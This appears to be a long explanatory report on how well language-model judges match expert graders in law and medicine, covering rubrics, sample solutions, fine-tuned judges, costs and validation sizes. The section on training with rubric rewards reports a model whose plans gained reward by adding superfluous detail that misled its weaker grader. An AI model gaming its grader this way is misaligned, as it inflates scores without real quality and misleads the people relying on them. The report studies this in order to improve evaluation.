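On a set of public-law scripts from German exams, GPT-5's agreement with the instructor rose from 0.58 without help to 0.91 with a sample solution and a grading scheme. (The measure is a version of kappa that penalises large differences more than small ones.) Human assistants also agreed with the instructor at 0.91, so the two documents closed the whole gap between GPT-5 and the assistants. On criminal-law scripts, they raised agreement from 0.31 to 0.60, but there is no human figure for comparison.

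These results are excellent, but the public-law set had only 16 scripts, and the same two documents lowered agreement for GPT-5.1. The results are therefore weak evidence that the whole gap would close elsewhere.

### When one error should decide the grade

A total score can also be wrong because an expert would treat one error as decisive. Nagl reports that on the Polish public procurement exam, a model judge gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100. The official committee gave them 8 to 37 points and failed all three because each contained a cardinal error, one so serious that it outweighs the rest of the answer.

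The judge had the committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis, which makes a lack of legal knowledge a less convincing explanation. It may have missed the errors anyway, or noticed them and taken off only a few points. Three judgments are too few to show how often this happens, but a difference of at least 48 points is far larger than ordinary disagreement between examiners.

Adding up points makes such errors easy to outweigh. *PRBench* deducts at most 10 points for each error in its most serious class, which includes errors that make an answer "fundamentally invalid". For the question about the bank's liquidity, the first eight criteria alone are worth 68 points, so an answer that met every positive criterion and made one such error would still score at least 85%.

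Nagl recommends that examiners define cardinal errors in advance and decide whether to deduct points or lower the final grade for each. One option is to cap the score of any answer with such an error at, say, 40 points, whatever its merits. A few lines of ordinary code can apply the cap after the judge has marked the criteria.

A cap would help when a judge detects a serious error but gives it too little weight, not when the judge misses the error. It would also make false reports of serious errors more harmful, because a single one could fail a good answer. An expert should therefore check the capped answers. Nobody has tested whether a cap would have caught the three Polish judgments.

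### When a model trains on rubric scores

Rubric scores can also serve as training rewards, which gives a model a strong incentive to exploit whatever the scores miss. In *Training AI Co-Scientists Using Rubric Rewards*, Goel, Hazra and colleagues (2025) trained Qwen3-30B to write research plans. A language model had extracted a research goal and ten criteria from each of several thousand published papers. A copy of the original Qwen3-30B graded each plan, and the reward was the share of criteria the plan met, with a penalty for plans over 750 words.

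Experts didn't write the rubrics, but experts later rated 84% of the criteria as necessary for a good plan. For 100 research goals, 25 machine learning experts compared the trained model's plans with the original model's, with three experts judging the plans for each goal.

| Question | Trained model's plan preferred |
|---|---|
| Which better meets the stated requirements? | 77.1% |
| Which would lead to better research results? | 73.4% |
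| Which is sounder? | 72.5% |
| Which is more useful overall? | 70.0% |
| Which is clearer to carry out? | 43.7% |
| Which is more feasible? | 36.4% |

Training on rubric scores produced plans that experts usually preferred as a whole, which is good evidence that imperfect total scores can still favor better plans. The experts also marked the criteria themselves and found that the trained model met more of them (79.8% against 73.8%).

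But the plans became harder to carry out and needlessly complex. The grader's instructions included a general guideline about cost and effort, which was meant to prevent this. During training, the grader judged that the plans were improving on that guideline, which raised the trained model's reward, but Claude Sonnet 4, a stronger model, judged that they were getting worse.

The overall scores also diverged after about 120 training steps, when the training grader's scores kept rising but Claude's stopped. Later plans contained superfluous details that may have misled the weaker grader, so Goel and colleagues used the model from step 100. Checking the scores with a stronger judge helped them decide when to stop, though this check wouldn't reveal a problem that both judges missed.

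They also made individual criteria reflect more of the whole plan. A criterion counted as met only if the relevant part of the plan also followed seven general guidelines, including being consistent with the rest of the plan and having no overlooked flaws. In a test with a smaller model, scores rose from 12.0% to 29.7% when training used both the specific criteria and the guidelines, but only to about 20% with either alone. However, Claude graded these plans using the same combination, so the test favoured the model trained on it.

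The researchers then had a panel of three strong models give overall verdicts on the same pairs of plans the experts had judged. The panel's majority verdict had a kappa of only 0.297 with the experts' majority. If both groups favoured the trained model 70% of the time, that kappa would mean they agreed on about 70% of pairs, which a judge could match by always choosing the trained model. The panel could therefore help show which model is better on average, but it was unreliable for choosing between two particular plans.

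The experts may not have agreed much better with each other. They were unanimous on 33 of the 100 goals, and all but two of those verdicts favoured the trained model. If each expert had independently chosen the trained model 70% of the time, they would have been unanimous on about 37 goals. Tied scores could have lowered the number of unanimous verdicts, but there is little sign that the experts shared a view of individual plans. Without knowing how well experts agree with each other, we can't tell how much of the disagreement between judges and experts comes from the judges' errors.

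### Testing the total before using it

Developers can check whether a rubric ranks answers sensibly before they rely on it. For *LexRubric*, Chen and colleagues had three models of different sizes from the same family answer each question, then scored the answers with that question's rubric. They flagged rubrics that scored a smaller model above a larger one or barely separated them. A coding agent suggested repairs, and legal experts reviewed them. The researchers then removed questions whose rubrics still didn't separate the models well.

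This check is easy to run and would catch mostly tied criteria. But a larger model doesn't always write the better answer, so the check may remove correct rubrics for questions on which a smaller model does well. If larger models tend to write longer answers, it may also favour rubrics that reward length.

Experts' own preferences would be a better standard. An expert could choose the better answer in each of 50 pairs, with answers of similar length and without looking at the rubric, then check how often the rubric totals favour the same answer. A match rate of 75% would have a margin of error of about 12 points. This is precise enough to identify a rubric that does no better than guessing, but not to choose between two reasonable ones.

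The pairs on which the expert and the rubric disagree are the most useful, because the expert can explain what decided the choice. If the rubric leaves out that factor, it needs a new criterion. If the rubric includes the factor but gives it too few points, the rubric needs a different weight or a cap. The revised rubric then needs testing on new pairs, since it will do well on the pairs used to revise it.

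Pairwise comparisons may be a simpler way to rank models than rubric scores, and they took the attorneys in *JudgmentBench* less than half as long. But as Nagl points out, a preference doesn't explain what was wrong with the losing answer. A hospital deciding whether to use a model for discharge summaries needs to know whether the model omits drug allergies, even if physicians prefer its summaries to every other model's.

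## Does training a judge on expert verdicts work better than prompting one?

The remedies described so far change what a judge reads, but some differences from experts can remain even when all of them are used. GPT-5 marked far fewer HealthBench criteria as met than physicians did, even though it had the same criteria. Training a judge on experts' verdicts could correct a tendency like this without anyone having to describe it in a prompt.

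### How developers make a fine-tuned judge

Developers first have experts grade a set of answers. Each verdict becomes a training example, with the question, the answer and the criterion as the input and the expert's verdict as the correct output. Training then adjusts the model's weights $\theta$ to make the experts' verdicts more probable, by minimising

$$L(\theta) = -\sum_i \log p_\theta(y_i \mid x_i)$$

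where $x_i$ is an input and $y_i$ is the expert's verdict on it. If the expert's verdict is "not met" and the model gives it a probability of 0.2, that example adds 1.61 to the total. Raising the probability to 0.8 cuts this to 0.22. Finally, the developers compare the judge with experts on graded answers that they kept out of training.

The first fine-tuned judges learned mostly from other models. Prometheus (2023) learned from GPT-4's scores how to apply thousands of criteria. *An Empirical Study of LLM-as-a-Judge for LLM Evaluation* (Huang, Qu and colleagues, 2024) tested it alongside three similar judges, JudgeLM, PandaLM and Auto-J. On Prometheus's own test set, its scores correlated at 0.86 with the GPT-4 scores used as the standard, compared with 0.74 for a later GPT-4. But on another judge's test set, where the task was to choose between two answers, Prometheus agreed with people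 only 45% of the time, compared with 76% for GPT-4. All four judges did worse than guessing when the worse answer was longer or more fluent.

Developers later trained judges for narrow tasks in a single field. Medical examples include judges that grade students' clinical exams, detect invented facts and rate summaries of patient records. They learned from either many graded examples or synthetic data.

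### The ClinConsensus judge

Zheng, Li and colleagues (2026) built *ClinConsensus*, a Chinese benchmark of 2,500 medical cases, each with 30 yes-or-no criteria from physicians. They also trained a judge for it by adjusting all the weights of Qwen3-8B, a small open model with 8 billion parameters, on 52,209 physician verdicts. They set aside another 5,933 verdicts for tuning.

The test used 82,500 verdicts on 11 models' answers to 250 cases. Two groups of physicians graded the answers independently. Group 1 had 90 physicians, mostly residents, and Group 2 had 45 physicians, who were more senior. The table gives each judge's macro F1 against each group.

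| Judge | Group 1 | Group 2 | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1, prompted | 0.779 | 0.738 | 0.759 |
| Qwen3-8B, untrained | 0.782 | 0.771 | 0.777 |
| Qwen3-8B, trained | 0.844 | 0.808 | 0.826 |

Training raised the average by 0.049. Because "met" and "not met" were about equally common, this means roughly five more matching verdicts per hundred. GPT-5.1 finished last, probably in part because it was too strict. It marked 36.9% of criteria as met, while the two groups marked 51.0% and 54.3%.

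The two groups of physicians had an average macro F1 of 0.772 with each other, ranging from 0.706 to 0.837 depending on which model's answers they graded. Qwen3-8B already scored 0.777 before training. By this measure there was no gap to close, so the usual calculation of the share of the gap recovered doesn't work here.

But a judge could agree with physicians more often than they agree with each other. If the groups are equally accurate and their mistakes are independent, an agreement of 0.772 means each is right about 87% of the time. A perfect judge would then score about 0.87 with either group, and training would have closed about 53% of the gap to that score. This estimate is rough because physicians also share some mistakes.

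Zheng and colleagues don't say which group's verdicts they used for training. The gain was larger with Group 1 (0.062) than with Group 2 (0.037), as we would expect if most of the training verdicts came from Group 1. In that case, Group 2 is the fairer test, and the share falls to about 38%.

### New models, familiar cases

The judge was trained on answers from 12 models and tested on answers from 11 others. Zheng and colleagues don't say whether the test cases were also new, but their figures suggest they weren't. Each group of physicians graded 23 sets of model answers to the same 250 cases, which matches the total of 12 training models and 11 test models. If the training verdicts came from these sets, each of the 7,500 criteria in the test would have appeared in training about seven times on average, paired with different answers.

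Such a test shows that a judge can grade new models' answers to familiar questions, which is useful for a benchmark whose questions stay the same as new models come out. But the judge could do well partly by remembering how hard each criterion is to meet. If only 2 of the 12 training models met a criterion, always marking it "not met" would probably be right for most of the test models too. A good control would be a program that ignores the answers and repeats the most common training verdict for each criterion.

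Holding out whole cases tests whether a judge can apply what it learned to new patients and, if each case has its own rubric, to new criteria. Holding out an entire specialty or field tests whether the judge learned something general about how experts grade.

Judges do seem to perform better on questions from their training. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2025) trained three open models to pick the correct answer from two, using maths problems and multiple-choice questions from 14 subjects. Nearly all the judges trained on maths did worse on new questions than on new answers to their training questions. The ClinConsensus judge would therefore probably score below 0.826 on new cases.

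Trained judges can also become less accurate when the models they grade change. Maths judges trained on weaker models' answers all did worse on stronger models' answers. Part of this drop could be because stronger models make subtler mistakes. But when Singh and colleagues retrained the judges on stronger models' answers, accuracy on the same test rose by up to 7.6 points, so the old training data also contributed. The retrained judges were still almost as good on the weaker models' answers, and some were better.

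These questions all had a known right answer, which a judge could partly memorise. The effect may be smaller for expert verdicts on answers to open-ended questions, which have no single right answer to memorise.

### Training on a few cases and testing on new ones

In *Scaling Clinical Judgment to Evaluate Medical AI*, Buckley, Kanjee and colleagues (2026) built a judge called PrecepTron by training Qwen3-32B on scores that physicians gave in earlier studies of medical reasoning. For each of five tasks, they trained it on only 2 to 46 cases and tested it on the rest.

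With so few examples, they used low-rank adaptation, which leaves the original weights alone and learns a small correction to each weight matrix $W$:

$$W' = W + c\,BA$$

Here $c$ is a fixed scaling factor, and $B$ and $A$ are two thin matrices. A $W$ with 5,000 rows and 5,000 columns contains 25 million weights, but with the thickness of 16 used for PrecepTron, $B$ and $A$ together contain only 160,000. Buckley and colleagues suggest that having so few weights to train, along with a short training run, keeps the model from memorising the examples.

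The table shows agreement before and after training, the physicians' agreement with each other, and the share of the gap that training closed. On the two diagnosis tasks, two scores count as agreeing if they are within one point of each other on a scale from 0 to 5. On the other tasks, they can differ by up to 10% of the maximum score. The kappa used here penalises large differences more than small ones.

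| Task | Agreement: before, after | Physicians | Share | Kappa: before, after | Physicians | Share |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing difficult published cases | 82%, 92% | 92% | 100% | 0.55, 0.71 | 0.68 | Over 100% |
| Diagnostic reasoning | 46%, 61% | 67% | 71% | 0.62, 0.80 | 0.92 | 60% |
| Treatment and management decisions | 72%, 80% | 95% | 35% | 0.75, 0.78 | 0.90 | 20% |
| Consultation notes | 76%, 81% | 77% | Gap too small | 0.54, 0.80 | 0.83 | 90% |
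| Diagnosing emergency patients | 87%, 91% | 88% | Gap too small | 0.68, 0.60 | 0.66 | No gap |

Training clearly helped on most tasks, but the shares are uncertain. The physicians' figures come only from answers that at least two physicians had scored. The kappa of 0.80 for consultation notes comes from a single training run. Three runs averaged 0.72, which would reduce the share from 90% to 62%. The diagnostic reasoning test has 185 answers but only four cases, and the management decisions test has only three cases.

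On emergency patients, agreement rose while kappa fell, which can happen when a judge stays near the most common scores. Buckley and colleagues tried to discourage this by repeating examples with rarer scores during training, so that high scores wouldn't dominate. Without this step, average kappa on consultation notes dropped from 0.72 to 0.51, while agreement dropped only from 79% to 77%.

### Would a better prompt have done as well?

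Training Qwen3-32B on expert verdicts does not seem to work better than prompting it. When Buckley and colleagues put five physician-scored examples in its prompt, agreement on consultation notes fell from 76% to 67%. When they used a program called GEPA to search for a better prompt with the same training cases, agreement on management decisions fell from 72% to 63%. Both methods helped on some tasks, but not consistently.

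The result is different when PrecepTron competes with larger models that had only the rubric. The next table averages the five tasks.

| Judge | Average agreement | Average kappa |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, untrained | 73% | 0.63 |
| PrecepTron | 81% | 0.74 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro, prompted | 79% | 0.75 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, prompted | 72% | 0.70 |
| GPT-5, prompted | 70% | 0.67 |

Training on expert verdicts therefore made a 32-billion-parameter model about as good as Gemini 3.1 Pro was without it. On four of the five tasks, at least one of the three large models agreed with physicians at least as closely as PrecepTron did.

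It is hard to know which model to prompt, because the best one depends on the task. Gemini agreed with physicians 68% of the time on diagnostic reasoning, while Claude and GPT-5 agreed only 28% and 30% of the time. Claude did best on consultation notes and management decisions. A developer needs physicians' scores to find the best model for a task, but can use them to choose a prompted judge instead of training a new one. It makes sense to try this first, unless patient data can't leave the hospital. In that case, PrecepTron has a clear advantage because it runs on a single 80-gigabyte graphics card.

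The large models in this comparison received no examples or optimised prompt. Huynh and colleagues found that examples helped GPT-4o, but not Llama, grade essays, so prompting may work with stronger models even though it failed with Qwen3-32B.

### Specialised judges without expert training

Another kind of specialised judge, the *decision model*, returns a probability for each permitted verdict, such as "met" or "not met", and writes no text. *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges* compares two decision models, TypeSafe's Jev and Perplexity's Decider, with three smaller commercial models that judge from a prompt.

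On HealthBench criteria, Jev matched the physicians' majority verdict 77.1% of the time and the Decider 75.4%, while the prompted judges ranged from 70.4% to 79.6%. On chemistry answers graded by teaching assistants, these two decision models scored 81.0% and 80.3%, slightly above the prompted judges' 76.1% to 79.2%. Across all the tests, the prompted judges cost 29 to 357 times as much to run as the decision models.

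These results are evidence for cheap judges, but not for training on expert verdicts. TypeSafe hasn't disclosed Jev's training data, and about 85% of the Decider's examples come from a public collection of general language tasks. That collection includes ratings from HelpSteer2, one of the test datasets. The Decider scored 63.1% on HelpSteer2, compared with 54.6% for the best prompted judge, but some of this lead may come from its having learned how HelpSteer2's raters score. Familiar cases raise the same doubt about the ClinConsensus judge.

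A cheap judge could decide the easy cases and pass uncertain ones to a stronger model. Huang and colleagues matched GPT-4's accuracy this way at half the cost. But this won't raise accuracy much if both judges make the same mistakes. When Jev was confidently wrong on tasks with graded scales, the prompted judges gave the same wrong verdict 96% of the time, about twice the rate expected if their mistakes were independent. A judge trained on experts' verdicts might make different mistakes from a prompted one, which would make the two more useful together.

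### Why GPT-5.1 still produced the main scores

Zheng and colleagues used GPT-5.1 for the benchmark's main scores, although their trained judge agreed with physicians more closely. One reason was that GPT-5.1 wasn't trained on the benchmark's physician verdicts, so the scores wouldn't depend on a judge made specially for the benchmark. This is a sensible precaution, particularly if some of the cases were in the trained judge's training data.

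Their other reason for preferring GPT-5.1, that its strictness makes the scores conservative, is weaker. The main score gives an answer no credit unless it meets at least 10 of the 30 criteria. Zheng and colleagues chose that threshold because physicians' own answers met an average of 10.19 criteria when other physicians graded them. But GPT-5.1 is a much stricter grader than the physicians. On the test cases, the average model answer met about 16 criteria when physicians graded it and only about 11 when GPT-5.1 did. Many answers that physicians would have passed therefore probably received no credit.

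The choice of judge also affects how the models rank. The two judges' rankings, based on the share of criteria each model met, had a correlation of 0.79. GPT-5.2 came first with both, but Qwen3.5 Plus entered the top three only with the trained judge, which is also a Qwen model. The trained judge may favor related models, or it may be correcting GPT-5.1's errors. Comparing both rankings with the physicians' verdicts on the 250 shared cases would help show which explanation is right.

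### Inherited leniency and unfamiliar fields

A judge trained to reproduce a group's verdicts can also learn that group's mistakes. In one of Buckley and colleagues' cases, a 70-year-old woman had an abnormal passage between her oesophagus and the sac around her heart, a complication of treatment for an irregular heartbeat. Given only the first few words of the case, GPT-5 suggested an overactive thyroid and ordinary heart rhythm problems. PrecepTron, the trained judge, gave this answer 5 out of 5, the score for a list that contains the correct diagnosis. Buckley and colleagues call the verdict borderline and suggest that PrecepTron may have learned this leniency from the physicians who scored its training examples.

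PrecepTron also reproduced the main findings of five published studies without new human grading. That makes it useful for grading new models by the same standard, but the agreement doesn't confirm that the original physicians were right, because PrecepTron was trained on their scores.

Buckley and colleagues suggest training separate judges on different groups of experts, such as generalists and specialists, to see whether a study's conclusions change. The same approach might work for the psychiatrists who disagreed on principle in the study by Jafari and colleagues, with one judge trained to apply each psychiatrist's standard.

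Training can also make a judge less responsive to its instructions. When Huang and colleagues asked Prometheus to look specifically for toxic content, it was right 77.1% of the time, down from 81.2% with its original general prompt. GPT-4 scored 94.5%. If an expert later corrects a criterion, a trained judge may keep applying the old standard. Prometheus is an early model, and newer ones may keep more of their ability to follow instructions. Developers should still check this by changing a criterion and seeing whether the verdicts change.

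Neither Zheng and colleagues nor Buckley and colleagues tested their judge outside medicine. PrecepTron is a set of judges with a separate correction for each scoring rubric, though the two diagnosis tasks share a correction because they use the same rubric. Buckley and colleagues warn that a judge's results on one task don't show it will work on another.

ClinConsensus groups its cases into eight areas of medicine, so researchers could train a judge on seven and test it on the eighth. A harder test would give the same judge the legal answers in PRBench, where experts have already marked the criteria. If it agreed with those experts more closely than the untrained model did, it would have learned something about how experts in general read criteria, beyond the habits of one group of physicians.

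## What does the expert labour cost, and when does it pay?

Physicians supplied more than 50,000 verdicts to train the ClinConsensus judge, whereas anyone can write a persona prompt in a minute. The remedies also differ in when experts must repeat the work.

| Remedy | What experts supply | When they must do it again |
|---|---|---|
| Persona prompt | Nothing | Never |
| Reference answer | One model solution per question | For each new question |
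| Rubric | Usually 10 to 30 criteria per question, often with points | For each new question |
| Fine-tuned judge | Anything from graded answers to a few cases to tens of thousands of verdicts | When the task, the standard or the graded models change |

All four also need a validation set, meaning answers that experts grade independently so that the developer can check whether the remedy worked.

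### Published prices

| Source | Expert work | Hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues | Reference answers and rubrics for 872 legal questions | – | About $154,000 |
| Chen and colleagues | Three experts' scoring of answers to 50 questions | – | About $221 |
| *JudgmentBench* | 3,069 rubric scores and comparisons | 242 | $48,500 (imputed) |
| Zheng and colleagues | 2,500 medical cases, each with a reference answer and 30 criteria | 35,000 to 40,000 (calculated) | About 1.6 million yuan |
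| Hisada and colleagues | Adapting 80 medical cases and grading one answer to each | 80 (planned) | About 860,000 yen |

For LexRubric, the Chinese legal benchmark, Chen and colleagues paid each expert $44.10 to $73.50 per question for work on the reference answer and rubric. Three experts worked on each question, so the average cost was about $177 per question. The finished benchmark has only 649 questions, so at least a quarter of the paid work went unused.

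Scoring answers with the finished rubrics cost only about $1.50 per question per expert. Each question had answers from six models, so if that amount covers all six, an expert received about 25 cents per answer.

The $48,500 for *JudgmentBench* is an estimate of what the attorneys' time was worth, since many of them worked for free. The estimate uses a rate of $1,000 an hour for attorneys from law firms and $125 an hour for those recruited through a data company. These rates imply that the law firms contributed about 21 of the 242 hours, but that those hours make up 43% of the total value. Attorneys took a median of 4.73 minutes to score an answer with a rubric and 1.92 minutes to compare two answers.

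Zheng and colleagues had 141 physicians write and review the ClinConsensus cases. Writing took about 8 hours for an easy case, 12 for a medium one and 16 for a hard one, and independent review added 2 to 4 hours. Multiplying these times by the number of cases at each level gives the 35,000 to 40,000 hours in the table. The stated cost works out to only 40 to 46 yuan (about $6) an hour, but that cost is a rough figure and the hours may be too high. At $125 an hour, the same work would cost $4 million to $5 million, so hours are a better guide than prices for planning a similar project elsewhere.

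Model judges are far cheaper than experts. Han and Kim paid $236.69 for 129,770 judge requests, or about 0.18 cents each, at the discounted batch rate for requests that can wait. The same money would pay an attorney at $125 an hour to score 24 answers.

A cheaper judge can match experts about as closely as a more expensive one. In the Japanese test, Claude Opus 5.5 cost 0.59 cents per verdict and Gemini 3.8 Flash on its low setting cost 0.08 cents, with nearly the same macro F1 scores (0.850 and 0.846). Hisada and colleagues had decided in advance to prefer the cheapest commercial judge that wasn't clearly worse than the best one, so they chose Gemini as their second judge. Their main judge, Qwen3.8-27B, ran on their own hardware and produced about 6,500 verdicts an hour on one graphics card.

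### When a rubric pays for itself

Suppose experts could either score every answer themselves or write a rubric once and let a model judge apply it. The rubric saves money after

$$N = \frac{C_{\text{rubric}}}{c_{\text{expert}} - c_{\text{judge}}}$$

answers, where $C_{\text{rubric}}$ is the cost of writing the rubric, and $c_{\text{expert}}$ and $c_{\text{judge}}$ are the costs of having an expert or the judge score one answer.

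At $125 an hour, 4.73 minutes of an attorney's time costs about $9.85. A judge that makes a separate request for each of 20 criteria costs about 4 cents per answer at the average price that Han and Kim paid. If the rubric takes two hours to write, it costs $250, and

$$N = \frac{250}{9.85 - 0.04} \approx 26$$

The two hours are an assumption, because the rubrics in *JudgmentBench* came ready-made. The hourly rate hardly matters if the same people write and score, since a higher rate raises both costs by the same proportion. The result is essentially the writing time divided by the scoring time, or 120 minutes divided by 4.73 minutes.

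A rubric that takes one hour to write breaks even after 13 answers. One that takes 10 to 20 hours, the time physicians spent on a whole ClinConsensus case, breaks even after about 130 to 255 answers.

The scoring time is also uncertain. The attorneys' judgments took 4.8 minutes on average, but from the two medians we would expect about 3.3. If slow judgments raised the average equally for both methods, scoring an answer took nearly 7 minutes on average, and the two-hour rubric starts saving time overall after about 18 answers.

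These are answers to the *same question*, because a new question usually needs a new rubric. The table shows the cost of grading answers to 100 questions, assuming each rubric takes two hours to write.

| Answers per question | Experts score every answer | Experts write rubrics, judge scores |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | $4,900 | $25,000 |
| 26 | $25,600 | $25,100 |
| 100 | $98,500 | $25,400 |

A developer who wants to compare five models once should therefore pay experts to score the answers, but one who tests every new version of a model on the same questions will soon save money with rubrics. Writing a rubric for each question would almost never save money when checking a live service, because users rarely ask the same question twice. A general rubric or a trained judge makes more sense there because it can grade answers to new questions.

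An extra hour spent revising a rubric raises the break-even point from 26 answers to 39. But if the revision changes the grading standard, someone must grade the old answers again. For 30 answers, that costs about $300 with experts and about $1 with a model judge, so revisions can make the judge more attractive.

The prices for LexRubric give a much less favourable result. At $177 per question and 25 cents per answer, the break-even point is about 700 answers per question, even before subtracting the cost of the judge. If the $1.50 covers only one answer, it is still about 120. Chen and colleagues tested 18 models, so at these prices experts could have scored all the answers for far less than the rubrics cost to write.

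However, those experts needed the rubrics to score, and so did the attorneys in *JudgmentBench*. When experts would use a rubric anyway, a developer has to pay for it with or without a judge. The savings from using a judge then only have to cover the cost of validating the judge, which happens once there are more answers to grade than experts graded for the validation set.

The rubric's full cost should be counted only if experts would otherwise work without one. No timing is available for attorneys scoring answers without a rubric, but the timing for attorneys comparing answers implies a cost of about $4 per comparison at $125 an hour. A $250 rubric therefore pays for itself once it replaces about 64 comparisons.

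Comparing every pair of answers is faster than scoring each answer only when there are few answers. Comparing every pair of three answers takes about 6 minutes, while scoring all three takes 14. With six answers there are 15 pairs, and the two methods take about the same time. With more than six, comparing every pair takes longer, although a developer could compare only some of the pairs.

### Having a model write the draft

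The most direct way to make a rubric pay sooner is to shorten the writing. Hisada and colleagues planned only one physician-hour per case when they adapted HealthBench to Japan, because a model prepared the drafts:

1. GPT-5.5 translated the conversations and criteria into Japanese.
2. With access to web search, it proposed a Japanese version of each criterion, replacing such things as drug names, emergency numbers and guidelines, and cited its sources.
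3. A specialist compared the original, the translation and the draft, then chose which version of each criterion to keep, or rewrote or deleted it. This had a budget of 30 minutes per case.
4. Two other physicians reviewed the result separately, without knowing who or what had written each criterion. They had 15 minutes each, during which they also graded a model's answer.
5. A group that included physicians settled the remaining problems. The planned hour doesn't include their time.

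Specialists kept the model's version for 80.7% of the criteria, kept the plain translation for 14.5%, and rewrote 4.4% from scratch. Both reviewers then approved 93.6% of the criteria without changes.

The rewriting rate was low partly because many criteria needed little change. The model had marked about half of the criteria as needing only translation, and specialists rewrote 3.6% of those. They rewrote 7.9% of the criteria whose content the model had reworked because the original didn't fit Japan.

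The approval rate is also weaker evidence of quality than it seems. At least one reviewer requested changes to 65 of the 1,020 criteria that both had reviewed, but both requested changes to at most three. If each had picked about 33 criteria at random, we would expect about one match. Two careful reviewers should often find the same clear faults, so the small overlap suggests that each missed many problems the other noticed, or that many requests were matters of taste.

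The developers also considered using the model to decide which cases needed a physician's attention. But its estimate of how much work a rubric needed matched the specialist's in only 33 of 79 cases, so physicians had to review every case in full.

### Do experts anchor on the draft?

People who edit a draft tend to keep more of it than they would have written themselves. Hisada and colleagues added independent reviewers partly because of this risk. But those reviewers saw criteria that a specialist had already approved, so the criteria could have influenced them in the same way.

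Some faults got past the specialists. One original criterion gave 10 points to an answer that "incorrectly states" that a herbal mix can't definitely cure migraines, although that statement is correct. The model had flagged the contradiction, but it remained until a reviewer corrected it later. The specialist on the postpartum depression case also accepted the contradictory criteria about skipping doses, even though the model had flagged them.

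Another criterion, "The response has no factually incorrect information", appears in eight of the 79 cases. One reviewer wanted to delete it from one case because nobody could judge it, but the final group kept it. An expert writing from scratch would be unlikely to produce a criterion that requires the judge to check every fact in an answer but doesn't include the correct facts.

The finished rubrics also stayed very close to the originals. Of 1,030 criteria, the physicians deleted 18, added 10 and changed the points of 14. This could be a sign of anchoring, but the physicians were also supposed to stay close to the originals to preserve HealthBench's clinical priorities. The model was instructed not to add, delete, merge or split criteria or change their points, so nearly every structural change had to come from a physician.

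The one-hour budget doesn't apply to writing a new rubric, because HealthBench's physicians had already decided what a good answer should contain and how much each point mattered. The Japanese physicians mainly checked whether those decisions held in another country. When a model drafts a rubric from the question alone, the expert must notice which requirements are missing, and a fluent list of plausible criteria may make that harder.

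Researchers could measure anchoring by having half of a group of physicians write rubrics from a model's drafts while the other half write rubrics for the same questions from scratch. They would then compare how well a judge using each set agrees with a separate panel of physicians. If agreement were lower with the draft-based rubrics, the hours saved by drafting would be worth much less.

### How large a validation set needs to be

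If a judge agrees with an expert on a share $p$ of $n$ independent items, the 95% margin of error is approximately

$$1.96\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

At 75% agreement, 100 items give a margin of error of 8.5 percentage points, so the true rate could plausibly be from 66% to 84%. The table shows how slowly the margin shrinks as items are added. The last two columns assume that one attorney makes one comparison per item.

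| Items | Margin at 75% agreement | Attorney hours | Cost at $125 an hour |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 8.5 points | 3.2 | $400 |
| 200 | 6.0 points | 6.4 | $800 |
| 450 | 4.0 points | 14.4 | $1,800 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 points | 32 | $4,000 |
| 1,800 | 2.0 points | 58 | $7,200 |

Estimating the expert ceiling requires a second expert to judge the same items, which doubles these figures.

When testing whether a remedy helped, only the items where it changes the result matter. Suppose that, out of 100 items, a persona prompt makes the judge newly agree with the expert on seven and newly disagree on three. Agreement rises by four percentage points, but if the prompt had no real effect, a split at least this uneven would still occur about one time in three.

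To have an 80% chance of detecting a real gain of $d$, a developer needs about

$$n \approx 7.84 \times \frac{c - d^2}{d^2}$$

items, where $c$ is the share of items on which the remedy changes whether the judge matches the expert. For a gain of four points with 10% of items changing, that is about 480 items. If 20% change, it is about 970.

Large gains take far fewer items to confirm. Confirming a 10-point gain takes about 150 items if 20% of items change. A 25-point gain, about the difference between self-written and human rubrics in RubricBench, would take fewer than 40 even if 35% of items changed.

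All these figures assume independent items. Twenty verdicts on one answer usually give less information than 20 verdicts on different answers, because one misunderstanding can affect several criteria. The loss depends on the data, and it was small in the Japanese validation set, which had 997 verdicts on only 77 answers. The best judge's macro F1 there was 0.851, with an interval of 0.826 to 0.874 after accounting for the grouping. About 850 independent verdicts would give the same precision.

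Checking individual criteria is therefore an efficient use of a physician's time, since each answer provides about 13 verdicts. But those 77 answers provide only 77 overall scores, so a developer who needs to know whether those scores are right has to collect many more answers.

### What an hour of expert time buys

Ideally, we could divide each remedy's gain in agreement by the expert hours it took. The published data rarely allow this.

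Writing a persona prompt takes no expert time, but testing whether it works does. Confirming a four-point gain with 480 comparisons would take an attorney about 15 hours and cost about $1,900.

Krumdick and colleagues measured large improvements from human-written reference answers, but there is no record of how long the experts spent on them. The gain from correcting 23 faulty references was also measured without a record of the time it took.

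For rubrics, RubricBench shows a large gain but doesn't report how many hours the work took. Hisada and colleagues report 80 planned hours, but physicians graded answers only with the adapted rubrics, so we can't tell how much that work improved the judge's agreement with Japanese physicians.

The gain from fine-tuning per hour of expert labour can be roughly estimated. Zheng and colleagues used about 58,000 physician verdicts for training and tuning, equivalent to grading about 1,940 answers on 30 criteria each. At the attorneys' pace of 4.73 minutes per answer, this would take about 150 hours and cost about $19,000 at $125 an hour. The judge's macro F1 rose by 0.049, or about 0.03 per 100 hours of grading. The physicians probably took longer than this, since most of the attorneys' rubrics had fewer criteria.

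At the same pace, the two groups of physicians would have needed about 430 hours to grade the test answers, nearly three times as long as the training set took. The estimate excludes the time spent writing the criteria, which a developer without an existing rubric would need to add.

*JudgmentBench* can be used to compare two uses of an attorney's hour, though it measures how well attorneys recovered the intended order of quality, not how well a model judge agreed with them. In an hour, an attorney could compare about 31 pairs of answers, and favoured the better one in 67% of them. An attorney using rubrics could score about 13 answers in the same time. This also gives about 13 pairs, since each set of three answers forms three pairs, but the scores favoured the better answer in only 54% of them. Comparisons therefore produced about 5.3 more correct choices per hour than guessing would, while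 rubric scores produced about 0.5 more.

Much of that tenfold advantage may come from length. The researchers estimated that length accounts for about 66% of the comparisons' improvement over guessing. If so, the other 34% amounts to about 1.8 more correct choices per hour than guessing, and the advantage falls to about 3.4 to one. That ratio is also uncertain because the rubric scores have not been corrected for length.

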